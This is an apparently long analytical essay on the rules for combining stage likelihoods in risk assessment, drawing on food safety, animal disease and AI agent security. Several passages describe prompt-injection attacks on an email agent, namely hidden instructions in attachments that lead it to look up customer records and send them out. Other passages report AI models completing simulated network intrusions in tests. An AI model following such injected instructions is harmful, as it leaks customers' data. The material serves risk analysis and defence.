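FAO and WHO illustrate this with tinned food. If each tin has a 0.0001 probability of containing botulinum toxin, about 1,000 in 10 million tins would be toxic. A probability of 0.01 is a hundred times larger, but if it is the yearly probability of one toxic tin anywhere in the world, it means one toxic tin a century on average.

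### Taking the likeliest pathway

An attacker could hide an instruction for the email agent in the message itself, an attachment, a linked web page, a calendar invitation or an old customer record. Each is the start of a different pathway, and a leak occurs if at least one pathway succeeds. If their compound probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then:

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

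The lower limit holds because at least one pathway succeeds whenever the most likely one does. The upper limit holds because the sum includes every case in which a pathway succeeds, and counts a case more than once when several pathways succeed together. If the pathways are independent, the exact probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ).

The maximum rule gives the harm the rating of its most likely pathway. This is the bottom of the range, so the rule is exact only if the other pathways succeed only when the most likely one does. Suppose the email agent has five independent pathways, each with a probability of 0.08. The maximum is 0.08, which is Low on the common scale, but the true probability is 1 − 0.92⁵, or 0.34, which is Medium. Adding the probabilities, as the NORA tool does for parallel routes, gives 0.40, which is slightly too high but also Medium.

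The maximum rule has a smaller worst-case error than the minimum rule. The sum of n probabilities is at most n times the largest, so the maximum is too low by at most a factor of n. With five correctly rated pathways, the maximum rule's rating is at most one band too low on the common scale. With five stages, the minimum rule can be too high by a factor of more than 100.

Horigan and colleagues describe a similar shortcut for a single stage with several independent causes, in which the assessor uses the cause with the "worst" rating. They recommend adding the causes instead, weighted by their contributions. FAO discusses the same choice for a risk with several kinds of impact. If its health, economic and social scores are 7, 7 and 3, the maximum is 7 with or without the economic impact. Because the scores are roughly logarithmic, FAO also suggests converting them to powers of ten, adding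 them and converting back, which gives 7.3. The same conversion works for pathways if their scores stand for orders of magnitude.

Dependence between pathways also affects the result. Suppose each of the five hidden instructions reaches the agent with probability 0.8, and the same filter then checks all five. The filter has a 0.1 probability of being broken and otherwise stops everything. Each pathway still has a probability of 0.08, but the probability of a leak is now 0.1 × (1 − 0.2⁵), just under 0.1. The maximum rule's rating of Low is therefore correct, and the formula for independent pathways gives a probability more than three times too high. An assessor can avoid this error by first calculating the probability that at least one instruction reaches the agent, then multiplying it by the probability that the shared filter is broken.

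### Errors in opposite directions

Some assessors draw the pathways to a harm as a tree (attack trees for AI agents are one example) and take the minimum over the stages of each pathway, then the maximum over the pathways. The minimum tends to overstate and the maximum tends to understate, so the net error can go either way. In these examples, the stage probabilities are conditional and the pathways are independent:

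| Tree | Rating from minimum and maximum | True probability | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pathways, each with three stages at 0.3 | Medium | 0.053 | Low |
| 4 pathways, each with two stages at 0.3 | Medium | 0.31 | Medium |
| 10 pathways, each with stages at 0.9 and 0.09 | Low | 0.57 | High |

The two errors almost cancel out in the middle row. In the other two rows, they put the trees in the wrong order. The tree rated Low is more than ten times as likely to result in harm as the first tree, which is rated Medium.

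Even with correct stage ratings, the minimum rule no longer guarantees against understatement when the assessor takes the maximum over pathways. Adding the pathways' minimums would restore the guarantee, since the sum is never below the true probability, but this requires numbers and the sum can be far above the true probability. For the first tree, the sum is 0.6 and the true probability is 0.053.

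### When the attacker tries again

Repeated attempts are also alternative ways for the harm to occur, so the same limits apply. With N attempts that each have probability p, the probability of at least one success is between p and the smaller of Np and 1.

If the attempts are independent, the derivation is short. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all N fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, and at least one succeeds with probability:

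1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For the email agent, multiplying geometric midpoints gave a probability of 0.0011 per attempt. At 0.001, which is still Very low, the rating rises quickly with the number of attempts:

| Attempts | Average number of leaks | At least one leak, if independent | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | Very low |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.00996 | Very low |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.095 | Low |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.63 | High |
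| 10,000 | 10 | 0.99995 | High |

If all the attempts succeed or fail together, the probability stays at 0.001 however many there are. This could happen if an attacker sends 10,000 copies of one message to an agent that always treats it the same way, and 0.001 is the assessor's probability that the message works at all.

If 10,000 independent attempts each have a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a leak, the company is almost certain to have some leaks, probably around ten. If the attempts all succeed or all fail together, it has a one-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 leaks. The average is ten leaks in both cases, but the two cases belong in different cells of a risk matrix, so an assessor who changes the likelihood row because of dependence may have to change the severity column too.

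Many real cases fall between these extremes. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the agent has a flaw that lets 0.5 percent of attacks through, and that no attack succeeds without it. The average probability per attempt is again 0.001, but the probability of a leak after 10,000 attempts is 0.2. A hidden common cause like this makes it more likely that all the stages of a pathway occur but less likely that at least one of many attempts succeeds, so assuming independence is cautious only for the attempts.

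Treating repeated attempts as independent is no longer cautious if the attacker learns from failure. Someone who guesses a three-digit code at random has a 63 percent chance of finding it within 1,000 tries, but someone who never repeats a guess is certain to find it.

### Birds, fruit and import volumes

Animal-health assessors face this problem whenever a country imports many units of the same product. The World Organisation for Animal Health tells them to consider import volume but, according to Horigan and colleagues, gives no detailed method. Many of the assessments that Horigan and colleagues reviewed rated a single animal or product without accounting for the number imported.

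The H5N1 assessment behind the bird-flu table did account for the number of birds. It rated the probability that an individual bird would bring in the virus in a given year as Low, Very low or Negligible, but the overall rating was High for a few species because so many of their birds migrated from some regions. The assessors also put the numbers of birds into verbal categories, from Very low (1 to 1,000) to Very high (over a million). Raising the rating for larger numbers of birds is clearly right, but the size of the increase is harder to check because birds in a flock infect one another and so are not independent attempts.

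*Qualitative Release Assessment to Estimate the Likelihood of Henipavirus* (Snary, Ramnial and colleagues, 2012) assesses how likely Hendra and Nipah viruses, which are carried by fruit bats and can kill people, were to enter the UK in a year. The analysts used a table based on the minimum rule to rate each animal, traveller or tonne of food, then combined that rating with the annual number of imports case by case, without a formula.

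For fruit from countries with outbreaks or infected bats, such as Malaysia and Australia, they rated both the probability that a tonne was contaminated and the probability that the virus survived the journey as Low, so the rating per tonne was Low. The annual rating was still Low, even though the UK imported 38,832 tonnes of this fruit in 2008.

The analysts rated the probability for bat meat from the same countries as High per tonne but Low per year. The annual probability can't be lower than the probability for one tonne unless less than a tonne arrives each year, and they described the quantity only as Very low. Because they judged each case separately, readers can't tell whether a quantity below one tonne explains the lower rating.

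### A graph for volume

In *Qualitative import risk assessment*, Kelly, Kosmider and colleagues (2018) looked for a more systematic method and first tried to calculate the annual rating entirely in words. The probability that all n imported units are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, but repeatedly applying the minimum table to 1 − p always gives 1 − p. The annual rating therefore equals the rating for one unit, whatever the volume. The minimum rule overstates the probability that all units are clean, and so understates the probability that at least one is infected.

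They therefore turned to numbers and drew a contour plot, a graph that shows the annual rating for any combination of p and n. If U is the upper end of the current band, the rating rises when:

n > ln(1 − U) / ln(1 − p)

The plot uses FAO's example bands, in which Very low ends at 0.0001. If the probability per unit is one in 10 million, it takes about 1,000 imported units to raise the overall rating to Low, but if it is one in 100,000, it takes only about ten. Both per-unit probabilities are rated Very low, so the per-unit rating and the import volume are not enough to determine the overall rating.

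The plot gave a higher annual rating than Snary and colleagues had for 11 of 15 combinations of product and region from the henipavirus study. The rating for fruit from countries with outbreaks or infected bats rose from Low to Very high. Even at a probability of 0.0001 per tonne, the bottom of FAO's Low band, 38,832 tonnes would include about four contaminated tonnes on average, and the probability of at least one would be 98 percent.

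This correction probably goes too far, because it leaves a second error in place: each tonne was rated Low by applying the minimum rule to two Lows. On FAO's bands, the product of two conditional probabilities rated Low is between 0.00000001 and 0.000001. With 38,832 tonnes, the annual probability would then be between 0.0004 and 0.04, a range from Low to High. However, Snary and colleagues defined their words without numbers (Low meant "rare but does occur"), so FAO's bands may not be what they had in mind.

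They mainly aimed to rank the routes, and the choice of method matters less for ranking. Fruit from the countries with outbreaks or infected bats, and from their neighbours, ranked at or near the top with either method.

Some of Kelly and colleagues' published results are also one band lower than their formula gives. They rate the neighbouring countries' fruit Medium, but 117,823 tonnes at the midpoint they used for Very low (one in 10 million) gives an annual probability of 0.012, which is High on FAO's scale. Their general example of a million units at the same midpoint should also be High (0.095), not Medium.

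The midpoint depends on an arbitrary lower bound for Very low. FAO defines Negligible only as indistinguishable from 0, so Kelly and colleagues set the boundary between Negligible and Very low at one in 10 billion for plotting. A boundary of one in 100 million would make the midpoint of Very low ten times higher, and the neighbouring countries' fruit would be rated Very high. They acknowledge that the choice is subjective and do not propose their bands as a general standard. The lowest bands matter most when the volume is large, as with New Zealand's apples.

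### Counting camel cheese

The number of units can be as uncertain as the probability. Horigan and colleagues cite a study of a fungus that infects amphibians. The study found enough undeclared trade in live amphibians to make it very likely that the fungus would reach the UK's natural environment.

The choice of unit can also change the answer. In *Assessing the aggregated probability of entry of a novel prion disease agent*, Horigan, Gale and colleagues used the contour plot to assess a brain disease found in Algerian camels. They estimated that 3.1 percent of camels were infected, based on the share with neurological signs at slaughter, although tests had confirmed only three Algerian cases. UK imports included 10,830 one-litre units of long-life camel milk a year and 11 kilograms of camel cheese, which they counted as 22 units of 500 grams. They rated the annual probability of entry Very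 high for the milk and High for the cheese.

The rating for cheese appears too low on FAO's bands. Every stage had a High rating, which FAO defines as at least 0.01. Even at 0.01 per unit, 22 independent units give an annual probability of 0.20, which is above the 0.1 where FAO's Very high band starts. If 3.1 percent of the units are contaminated, the annual probability is 0.50.

Counting the same cheese in 250-gram pieces would double the number of units and raise the result to 0.75, even though the amount of cheese was the same. That result would be wrong because it keeps the same probability per piece and treats two halves of one cheese as independent. The 10,830 units of milk raise a similar problem, since units filled from the same batch are probably either all contaminated or all clean.

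The analysts also note that their annual rating does not reflect how many contaminated products arrive. Once at least one is nearly certain to arrive, more imports barely change the probability, even if they greatly increase the harm.

### Twenty servings a year

Volume can also enter the calculation as a range. In an example from FAO, the assessor multiplies the probability that a serving is contaminated, the number of servings a person eats in a year and the probability that a contaminated serving causes illness:

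| Input or result | FAO's label | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Serving is contaminated | Very high | 0.1 to 1 |
| Servings per year | Medium | 10 to 20 |
| Illness from a contaminated serving | Low | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| Illness in a year | Low to Medium | 0.0001 to 0.02 |

The numbers are right, but the final label is wrong. FAO's High runs from 0.01 to 0.1, so a range that reaches 0.02 should be labelled "Low to High". The difference is small in this case, because only combinations near the top of all three ranges exceed 0.01, and the geometric midpoints multiply to 0.0014, which is Medium. But a decision-maker who saw only the label would not know that High was possible.

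Multiplying by the number of servings is a shortcut that works here because the probabilities are small. For 20 independent servings at 0.001 each, the shortcut gives 0.02 and the exact formula gives 0.0198. For 50 servings at 0.1 each, the shortcut gives 5, which is not a valid probability, while the exact formula gives 0.995.

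## Frameworks that rate AI failures stage by stage

Assessors have begun to apply these rules to AI systems, sometimes using several rules in one assessment. Van hamme and colleagues used the MATRA framework to assess a small booking company's AI agent. MATRA adapts NIST's guide and combines ratings using a two-way table, a maximum and a minimum.

An analyst using MATRA starts from a harm, such as the theft of customer records, and lists the objectives that an attacker must achieve for it to occur. Under each objective, the analyst lists the attack vectors, the concrete ways to achieve it in that system, and rates the likelihood of each as Low, Moderate or High. An objective takes the rating of its most likely vector, because an attacker will choose the easiest way. The harm takes the rating of its least likely objective. Finally, the analyst counts Low, Moderate and High as 1, 2 and 3 and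 multiplies likelihood by impact to get a risk score from 1 to 9.

### The stolen customer records

The agent is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can run commands, read files, browse the web and send messages. Its owner, a solo developer, gives it instructions through the messaging app Telegram and lets it answer customers' emails. In the main scenario, a malicious customer emails an attachment with hidden instructions. To steal other customers' records, the attacker must manipulate the agent into looking them up and then get the records out of the company.

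By default, the agent can upload the records with a command-line tool, email them, or hide them in the web address of an image in a Telegram reply, which the app fetches automatically. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox without network access blocks only the upload, because the email and Telegram tools run outside the sandbox. For those, the developer needs a list of permitted email recipients and a filter that removes suspicious web addresses from replies.

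| Controls | Manipulating the agent | Getting the records out | Likelihood of theft | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | High | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox | High | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox, recipient list and reply filter | High | Low | Low | 3 |

The sandbox alone reasonably leaves the score unchanged, because an attacker who loses one route can use another that is just as easy. Taking the minimum causes a less obvious problem in the last row. The agent still has to read customers' emails, so manipulation stays High. If the developer then made the agent ignore most hidden instructions, the score would still be 3, whether manipulation was rated High, Moderate or Low. It would fall only if manipulation were rated below Low, and MATRA has no such grade. On the common scale, however, going from High to Low would make the theft about 22 times less likely, using the geometric midpoints.

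The missing grade also means that a harm with High impact can never score below 3, which is Moderate risk in MATRA. In another scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, but the agent leaves the word "unpaid" out of the database command, so it cancels paid bookings too. If the agent has read-only access to the database, it can't cancel anything, and Van hamme and colleagues write that this removes the second objective entirely. Yet the score only drops from 6 to 3. Eight of the nine harms they identify for this agent have High impact, so each can score only 3, 6 or 9, and the likelihood rule determines which.

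Van hamme and colleagues advise developers to limit what an agent can do instead of relying on it to resist hidden instructions, since known defences make successful manipulation less likely but can't rule it out. That is a good reason, but the scores add little support for the advice. A defence that lowered the manipulation rating to Low would also have reduced the theft score from 9 to 3. Limits on the agent score better only because the analysts judged that no defence justified rating manipulation Low.

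Van hamme and colleagues also acknowledge that combining the minimum and maximum may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact, because the maximum rule ignores every path except the likeliest. They recommend looking at all feasible vectors alongside the score, which partly makes up for this, and leave a formal method to future work. Taking the minimum over objectives can still make the score too high.

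### Is capability fit a stage?

The rating of each vector comes from two other ratings. Capability fit compares the attacker's skill with the skill that the vector requires, so an unskilled customer has a High fit with an easy attack and a Low fit with a hard one. Residual success is the probability that the vector works despite the existing controls. MATRA combines them in this table, where the daggers mark results above the lower of the two ratings:

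| Capability fit | Residual success: Low | Residual success: Moderate | Residual success: High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate† |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High† |
| High | Moderate† | High† | High |

This step combines Low and High into Moderate, which is a fault. NIST's example table has the same fault if both ratings are probabilities of events that must occur. MATRA's next step avoids it by combining a Low objective and a High objective into Low. The score can therefore depend on where the analyst enters a requirement. Suppose an attack demands a skill that the attacker almost certainly lacks, and the company has no controls against the attack. If the analyst enters the skill requirement as a Low capability fit, the vector is Moderate and a harm with High impact scores 6. If the analyst makes "the attacker has the skill" a separate objective instead, the harm scores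 3.

The table is wrong if capability fit means the probability that the attacker can carry out the attack at all, because fit would then be a stage, and the combined rating should never exceed it. The table makes more sense if fit is an adjustment to the residual success rating, since a fit is a comparison rather than an event. A Moderate fit leaves that rating unchanged, a Low fit lowers it by one grade, and a High fit raises it by one, as far as the scale allows. This would be sensible if the residual success rating assumed an attacker of middling skill, because a better one would get past the same controls more often.

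How Van hamme and colleagues treat accidents supports this second reading. When no attacker is involved, as with the wrongly cancelled bookings, they replace capability fit with the probability that the AI makes the error. That probability is clearly a stage, and here they let it cap the result, so combining Moderate and High gives Moderate. The table would have given High and raised the score for the cancelled bookings from 6 to 9.

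However, their definition of residual success does not specify an attacker. An analyst who rates the controls with the unskilled customer in mind and then uses the table counts the lack of skill twice.

The final score of 3 for the stolen records also depends on capability fit. Under the table, a control that reduces residual success to Low brings the vector down to Low only if the fit is below High. For an unskilled customer, the score of 3 therefore holds only if every outgoing route requires at least moderate skill. If one route required little skill, its vector would stay at Moderate and the theft would score 6 even with all three controls in place. Van hamme and colleagues describe the attack as needing no technical sophistication beyond a convincing message with embedded instructions, so another analyst could reasonably score the theft 6.

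### Multiplying orders of magnitude

Nuclear and aerospace engineers have long used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate the probability of sequences of events that end in an accident. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues adapt it to general-purpose AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Assessors trace pathways from the AI's capabilities, its knowledge or what it has access to, through intermediate steps, to a harm in society. They rate the harm's severity on a six-level scale and its likelihood on a nine-level scale, and a spreadsheet converts each pair of ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9.

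Most of the likelihood levels are one order of magnitude wide. LL-8 runs from 0.1 to 1, LL-7 from 0.01 to 0.1, and so on down to LL-1, which runs from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million. LL-0 is for events less likely than 1 in a trillion.

Wisakanto and colleagues combine steps with the chain rule of probability. In their simplified example, assessors multiply the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if someone does. They also tell assessors to consider how one step changes the likelihood of the next. Unlike MATRA's minimum, the product gives credit for every safeguard. The difficulty is converting it back into a level:

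| Number of steps at LL-7 | Range of the product | Possible levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | LL-7 |
| 2 | 0.0001 to 0.01 | LL-5 or LL-6 |
| 3 | 0.000001 to 0.001 | LL-3, LL-4 or LL-5 |

The range widens with every step, even one at LL-8, whose probability could be anything from 0.1 to 1.

For two LL-7 steps, the geometric midpoints multiply to exactly 0.001, the boundary between LL-5 and LL-6. If each probability is equally likely to be anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale, independently of the other, the product is equally likely to fall in either level. Under the same assumptions, the product of three LL-7 steps falls in LL-4 two-thirds of the time and otherwise in LL-3 or LL-5. For a harm that kills at least 700 people, LL-3, LL-4 and LL-5 give risk levels of 2, 3 and 4. In their paper, Wisakanto and colleagues describe the multiplication but give no rule for choosing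 among the possible levels.

Assessors who have numbers can avoid most of this problem by multiplying them first and converting only the result to a level. In one of the paper's examples, testers get past a safety filter in 30 percent of attempts, and the assessor uses this as part of the evidence for one step. Three steps with conditional probabilities of 0.3 multiply to 0.027, which is LL-7. If the assessor first converts each 0.3 to LL-8, the product could be anywhere from LL-6 to LL-8.

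Some of the examples meant to help assessors judge likelihoods are wrong, and two of the errors involve compound events. The examples for LL-6 include rolling a double six three times in a row. One double six has a probability of 1 in 36, which is LL-7, but three in a row have a probability of 1 in 46,656, which is LL-4. Seven heads in a row, an example for LL-7, has a probability of 1 in 128 and belongs in LL-6. Both errors overstate the likelihood of a series of events, as people also tended to do in the marble experiments.

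The levels also leave a gap between 1 in a trillion and 1 in 100 million, and products of stage probabilities can easily fall in it. For example, two LL-4 steps multiply to between 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 100 million. For a harm that kills at least 3.5 million people, rounding up to LL-1 gives a risk level of 4 and rounding down to LL-0 gives 0, so the assessor's choice determines whether the spreadsheet shows any risk.

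The paper is also inconsistent about the unit of likelihood. The main text defines likelihood as the probability that the harm occurs within the assessment period, such as one or five years, but a note on the levels explains them per attempt. A probability of 0.005 per attempt is LL-6, but with 100 independent attempts in a year, the yearly probability is 0.39, which is LL-8. An assessor should therefore convert every step to the same unit before multiplying.

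When several pathways concern the same aspect of the AI, the summary report shows only the highest risk level among them. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum because an average would let milder scenarios dilute a severe one. The maximum still understates the risk when there are many similar scenarios, but a separate table shows how many scenarios have each combination of severity and likelihood.

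### Rating only the most plausible path

In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) avoid most of these calculations. They assess an AI system that gives medical guidance and can access patients' health records. Like Van hamme and colleagues, they draw attack trees, but they rate each path as a whole, on a scale from 1 (Rare) to 5 (Almost certain). The rating depends on how much technical skill and knowledge of the medical workflow an attacker would need. Each risk then gets the likelihood of its most plausible path.

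For the misdiagnosis of a critical illness, that path is a malicious instruction typed directly into the system. This requires no medical knowledge or special access, so they give it a likelihood of 4. The impact is 5, so the risk score is 4 × 5 = 20.

Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that if the developers secured the system against such instructions, other paths could become the main ones. By their ratings, the next most plausible path to a misdiagnosis exploits poorly managed user sessions. Its likelihood is 3 for an outsider and 4 for an insider who knows how the sessions work. Blocking the easiest path might therefore lower the likelihood of a misdiagnosis by one point or not at all.

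Rating whole paths saves the assessor from choosing a rule for combining stages, but it makes the ratings harder to check. For instance, the attack tree lists three conditions as necessary for poisoning the AI model: the attacker has access to the training data, the developers are retraining the model, and their data filtering is weak. But the likelihood table has only one rating, 2 to 3, for all forms of tampering with the model, so readers can't tell how much the need for all three conditions lowered it. The scale also describes effort more than probability ("Possible" means feasible with moderate effort or a misconfigured system), so multiplying the ratings would not help.

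One of the risks does require combining two ratings. An attacker who wants the system to carry out an unauthorised procedure, such as a scan that no doctor approved, would most plausibly combine a malicious instruction (likelihood 4) with manipulation of the software that plans and assigns tasks (likelihood 2 to 3). Nagaraja and Bahsi settle on 3 by "balancing" the two. But the combination can't be more likely than the manipulation alone, so 3 is the highest rating the inputs allow. That rating suits an insider who can edit the software's settings, but they rate the manipulation 2 for an outsider who does not know how the clinic works. The risk score would then fall from 12 to 8, below the 9 they give to the risk that one patient's information leaks into another's care.

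### What the EU Code of Practice leaves open

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025 that supports the EU's AI Act, calls for developers of the most advanced AI to model and estimate its large-scale risks, but it sets no official method for doing so. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts do not agree on what these are. They add that California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, and the safety commitments that developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit also leave most of the method undefined.

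According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the code also lets a company report a risk as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format, using words, numbers or both. One of the code's examples is a matrix entry with a probability of "unlikely" and an impact of "high". For an attack with four stages, such an entry does not show whether the company multiplied the stage likelihoods or took the lowest. The email agent's leak is Low under the minimum rule and Very low if geometric midpoints are multiplied, so two companies could agree on every stage and still report different overall likelihoods.

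The code also requires a safety margin when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for uncertainty in the assessment, such as tests that miss some of what a model can do, and for safeguards that attackers may get around. It could also cover errors from the combining rule, but its size would then have to depend on the rule. The minimum rule needs no margin for these errors on a single, correctly rated pathway, but multiplying unconditional probabilities can require a very large one, as in the example with skilled and unskilled attackers.

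Ziosi and colleagues report that most developers of advanced AI currently decide what is acceptable using capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards or stop a release once a model can do something dangerous. Thresholds require no rule for combining stages because they cover only one stage of the pathway. But Jackson and colleagues argue that capabilities are sources of risk and not risks in themselves, because harm also depends on who uses the model and how well the targets can defend themselves. A company can use a threshold to decide when to act, but not to estimate how likely the harm is or how much its safeguards have reduced that likelihood.

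Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, identify dependence as one of the main unsolved problems. They write that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, an assumption that is "rarely justified". One reason for assuming independence is that the number of possible correlations grows quickly. n parameters form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45.

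An assessor who only wants the compound probability of one pathway has less to estimate. For ten stages, the chain rule requires ten conditional probabilities, which are still hard to estimate, but no separate correlations. The 45 pairwise correlations would not be enough anyway, because they don't determine how often three or more stages occur together.

Some questions need a fuller model, such as how a company's estimate should change after an attack fails halfway, or how one safeguard affects several pathways. Jackson and colleagues compare numerical models of attack chains with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram that shows which events depend on which, with a table of conditional probabilities for each event. If a stage depends on k earlier stages, each of which either occurs or does not, its table needs 2ᵏ probabilities. Ten stages that each depend on all the earlier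 ones would need 1,023 in total. Assessors therefore have to decide which dependences to leave out, and experts may struggle to give reliable numbers for the rest.

The final decision about an AI model covers many harms, from cyberattacks to discrimination, and Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on combining them. Traditional methods include a weighted sum of all the risks, and some let a company accept an increase in one risk if it has reduced another by at least as much. But many AI harms are hard to measure on the same scale, and developers' safety frameworks mostly judge each risk separately. Ziosi and colleagues consider it an open question whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. If it should, an error in combining the stages of a single pathway could block a release.

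## Stage products compared with end-to-end results in AI tests

An assessor can check a combining rule only if somebody has also measured the end-to-end rate, the share of complete attempts in which the whole pathway succeeded. Few AI assessments have both kinds of number. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do. They propose common minimum thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities, and an appendix splits an intrusion into a company's network into eight stages, each with a conditional probability:

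| Stage | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Prepare the attack | 1.00 |
| Get into the network | 0.60 |
| Run software there | 0.50 |
| Gain wider privileges | 0.70 |
| Reach other machines | 0.65 |
| Collect data | 0.90 |
| Send the data out | 0.85 |
| Disrupt the victim's systems | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.084 |

They also have an end-to-end rate of 0.60, from a test in which an AI model completed a simulated intrusion in 6 of 10 attempts. They describe 0.084 and 0.60 as estimates of the same quantity and leave the sevenfold gap as an "open modelling question".

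Their estimates of the harm from AI use 0.60. Using 0.084 instead would reduce the yearly harm from this kind of attacker from $18 billion to $2.5 billion, but the total for all attackers would only fall from $68 billion to $52 billion. That is still far above their $1 billion benchmark, so their main conclusion holds with either value.

### Six runs out of ten

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built the test, a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, and estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's design. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version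 completed them in 6 of 10 attempts in May.

Every attempt uses the same way into the network, so the comparison should exclude the 0.60 probability of getting in. Without it, the product is 0.14 and the gap is a little over fourfold.

Six successes in 10 attempts give a wide 95 percent confidence interval, from 0.26 to 0.88. If the true rate were 0.14, six or more successes would occur about once in 1,100 such tests, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The lowest stage estimate, 0.50, is well inside the interval.

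That looks like a win for the minimum rule, but the other results fit the product better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 attempts, and a true rate of 0.14 would give at least that many 42 percent of the time. For the April version's 3 of 10, the figure is 15 percent. On the common scale, all six remaining stages are High, and the rules give:

| Rule or test | Probability | Rating |
|---|---|---|
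| Product of the six estimates | 0.14 | Medium |
| Product of six geometric midpoints | 0.125 | Medium |
| Salmon table | | Medium |
| Lowest of the six estimates | 0.50 | High |
| Bird-flu table | | High |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.20 | Medium |
| Mythos Preview, April | 0.30 | Medium |
| Mythos Preview, May | 0.60 | High |

If the three models really differ this much, one set of stage ratings cannot be right for all of them. The two versions of Mythos Preview may not differ in capability, however. If they were equally capable, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would occur 37 percent of the time.

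Failures are just as hard to interpret. Anterola and colleagues list a success rate below 0.05 for several earlier models that never completed the test, but 0 successes in 10 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.31. They also propose requiring extra safeguards once the lower end of the confidence interval for a model's completion rate is above zero. They chose this threshold so that the decision would not depend on a single lucky run, but one success in 10 runs puts the lower end at 0.0025, so a single success would still trigger the safeguards.

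### Figures for a different attacker

The stage estimates come from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report led by the research organisation SaferAI. Of the report's nine models of cyberattacks, the one used here describes skilled criminals who attack a small business with ransomware and get no useful help from AI. In the test, by contrast, an AI model tried to take over a simulated corporate network.

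SaferAI's own product is 0.064 because its model includes two stages, at 0.85 and 0.90, that Anterola and colleagues leave out. Each estimate also has a wide range. For running software, the most likely value is 0.50, the 5th percentile is 0.20 and the 95th percentile is 0.90. For the six stages after entry, the 5th percentiles multiply to 0.008 and the 95th percentiles to 0.50. The test result is therefore compatible with the stage estimates if nearly all of them are too low.

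The report also estimates the probability of each stage for attackers who use the best AI of October 2025. The most likely values for the stages after entry, including the two extra stages, multiply to 0.17, so accounting for AI assistance at that level narrows the gap only slightly.

The low product may well be about right for the human criminals. Murray and colleagues checked it against ransom payments. With 200 attacks a year per group and a success rate of 0.064, they calculated that criminals of this kind would collect about $600 million a year worldwide, compared with a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. A success rate of 0.60 would imply nearly $6 billion. The check is rough, since the number of attacks could be anywhere from 75 to 500 and they chose 200 partly by assuming a success rate of 10 percent. But even with 75 attacks, a success rate of 0.60 would imply over $2 billion.

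Dependence between stages could also explain the mismatch, but the available results cannot separate it from wrong inputs. By the chain rule, correct conditional probabilities for the tested model would multiply to its true success rate, so at least one of the six figures must be wrong for that model. An estimator may have overlooked that an attacker who has passed three stages is probably skilled, or the figure may describe a different attacker and network. Anterola and colleagues define the figures as conditional but list "cross-stage correlation" among the things they neglect, which adds to the confusion.

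Retries could also explain much of the gap. An AI agent that fails at a step can often try something else in the same run, and the test allows up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Folkerts and colleagues found that raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent. If each of the six estimates were for a single try, and the agent had one independent second try at every stage, the product would rise from 0.14 to 0.56. SaferAI's figures already allow for some retries, so this calculation probably overstates the effect.

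Counting how many runs reached each stage, and how many of those passed it, would show which estimates are too low. To investigate why, testers could then repeat the weakest stages with and without retries.

The same appendix contains a broader warning about long products. Besides the stage estimates, Anterola and colleagues assign each kind of attack an overall success rate without AI:

| Attack | Stages below 1.00 | Product | Overall rate assigned |
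|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Business email fraud | 3 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Ransomware against small firms | 6 | 0.037 | 0.20 |
| Network takeover | 7 | 0.084 | 0.50 |
| Attack on a hardened organisation | 7 | 0.014 | 0.20 |
| National-scale compromise | 7 | 0.004 | 0.10 |

The two columns agree for the short pathways and differ by a factor of 5 to 24 for the long ones. The overall rates are also the authors' assumptions, chosen so that total harm comes to $500 billion a year, so the gap is not independent evidence that the products are too low. It does show that people who estimate stages one at a time can get a product far from their own estimate of the whole pathway.

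### How SaferAI elicits stage probabilities

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure behind the SaferAI estimates. Analysts choose a scenario and split it into stages, leaving out steps that are merely helpful to the attacker and avoiding listing the same cause of failure twice. They then estimate each stage for an attacker without AI, using incident data and at least one expert reviewer. The figures that Anterola and colleagues borrowed come from this step.

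To test the review, the analysts gave one expert twelve probabilities, including three that they had falsified, along with the supporting reasons. The expert objected to all three. This is good evidence that the expert read carefully, but it does not show that the other nine were accurate. SaferAI's cyber report acknowledges that reviewers may anchor on a finished model.

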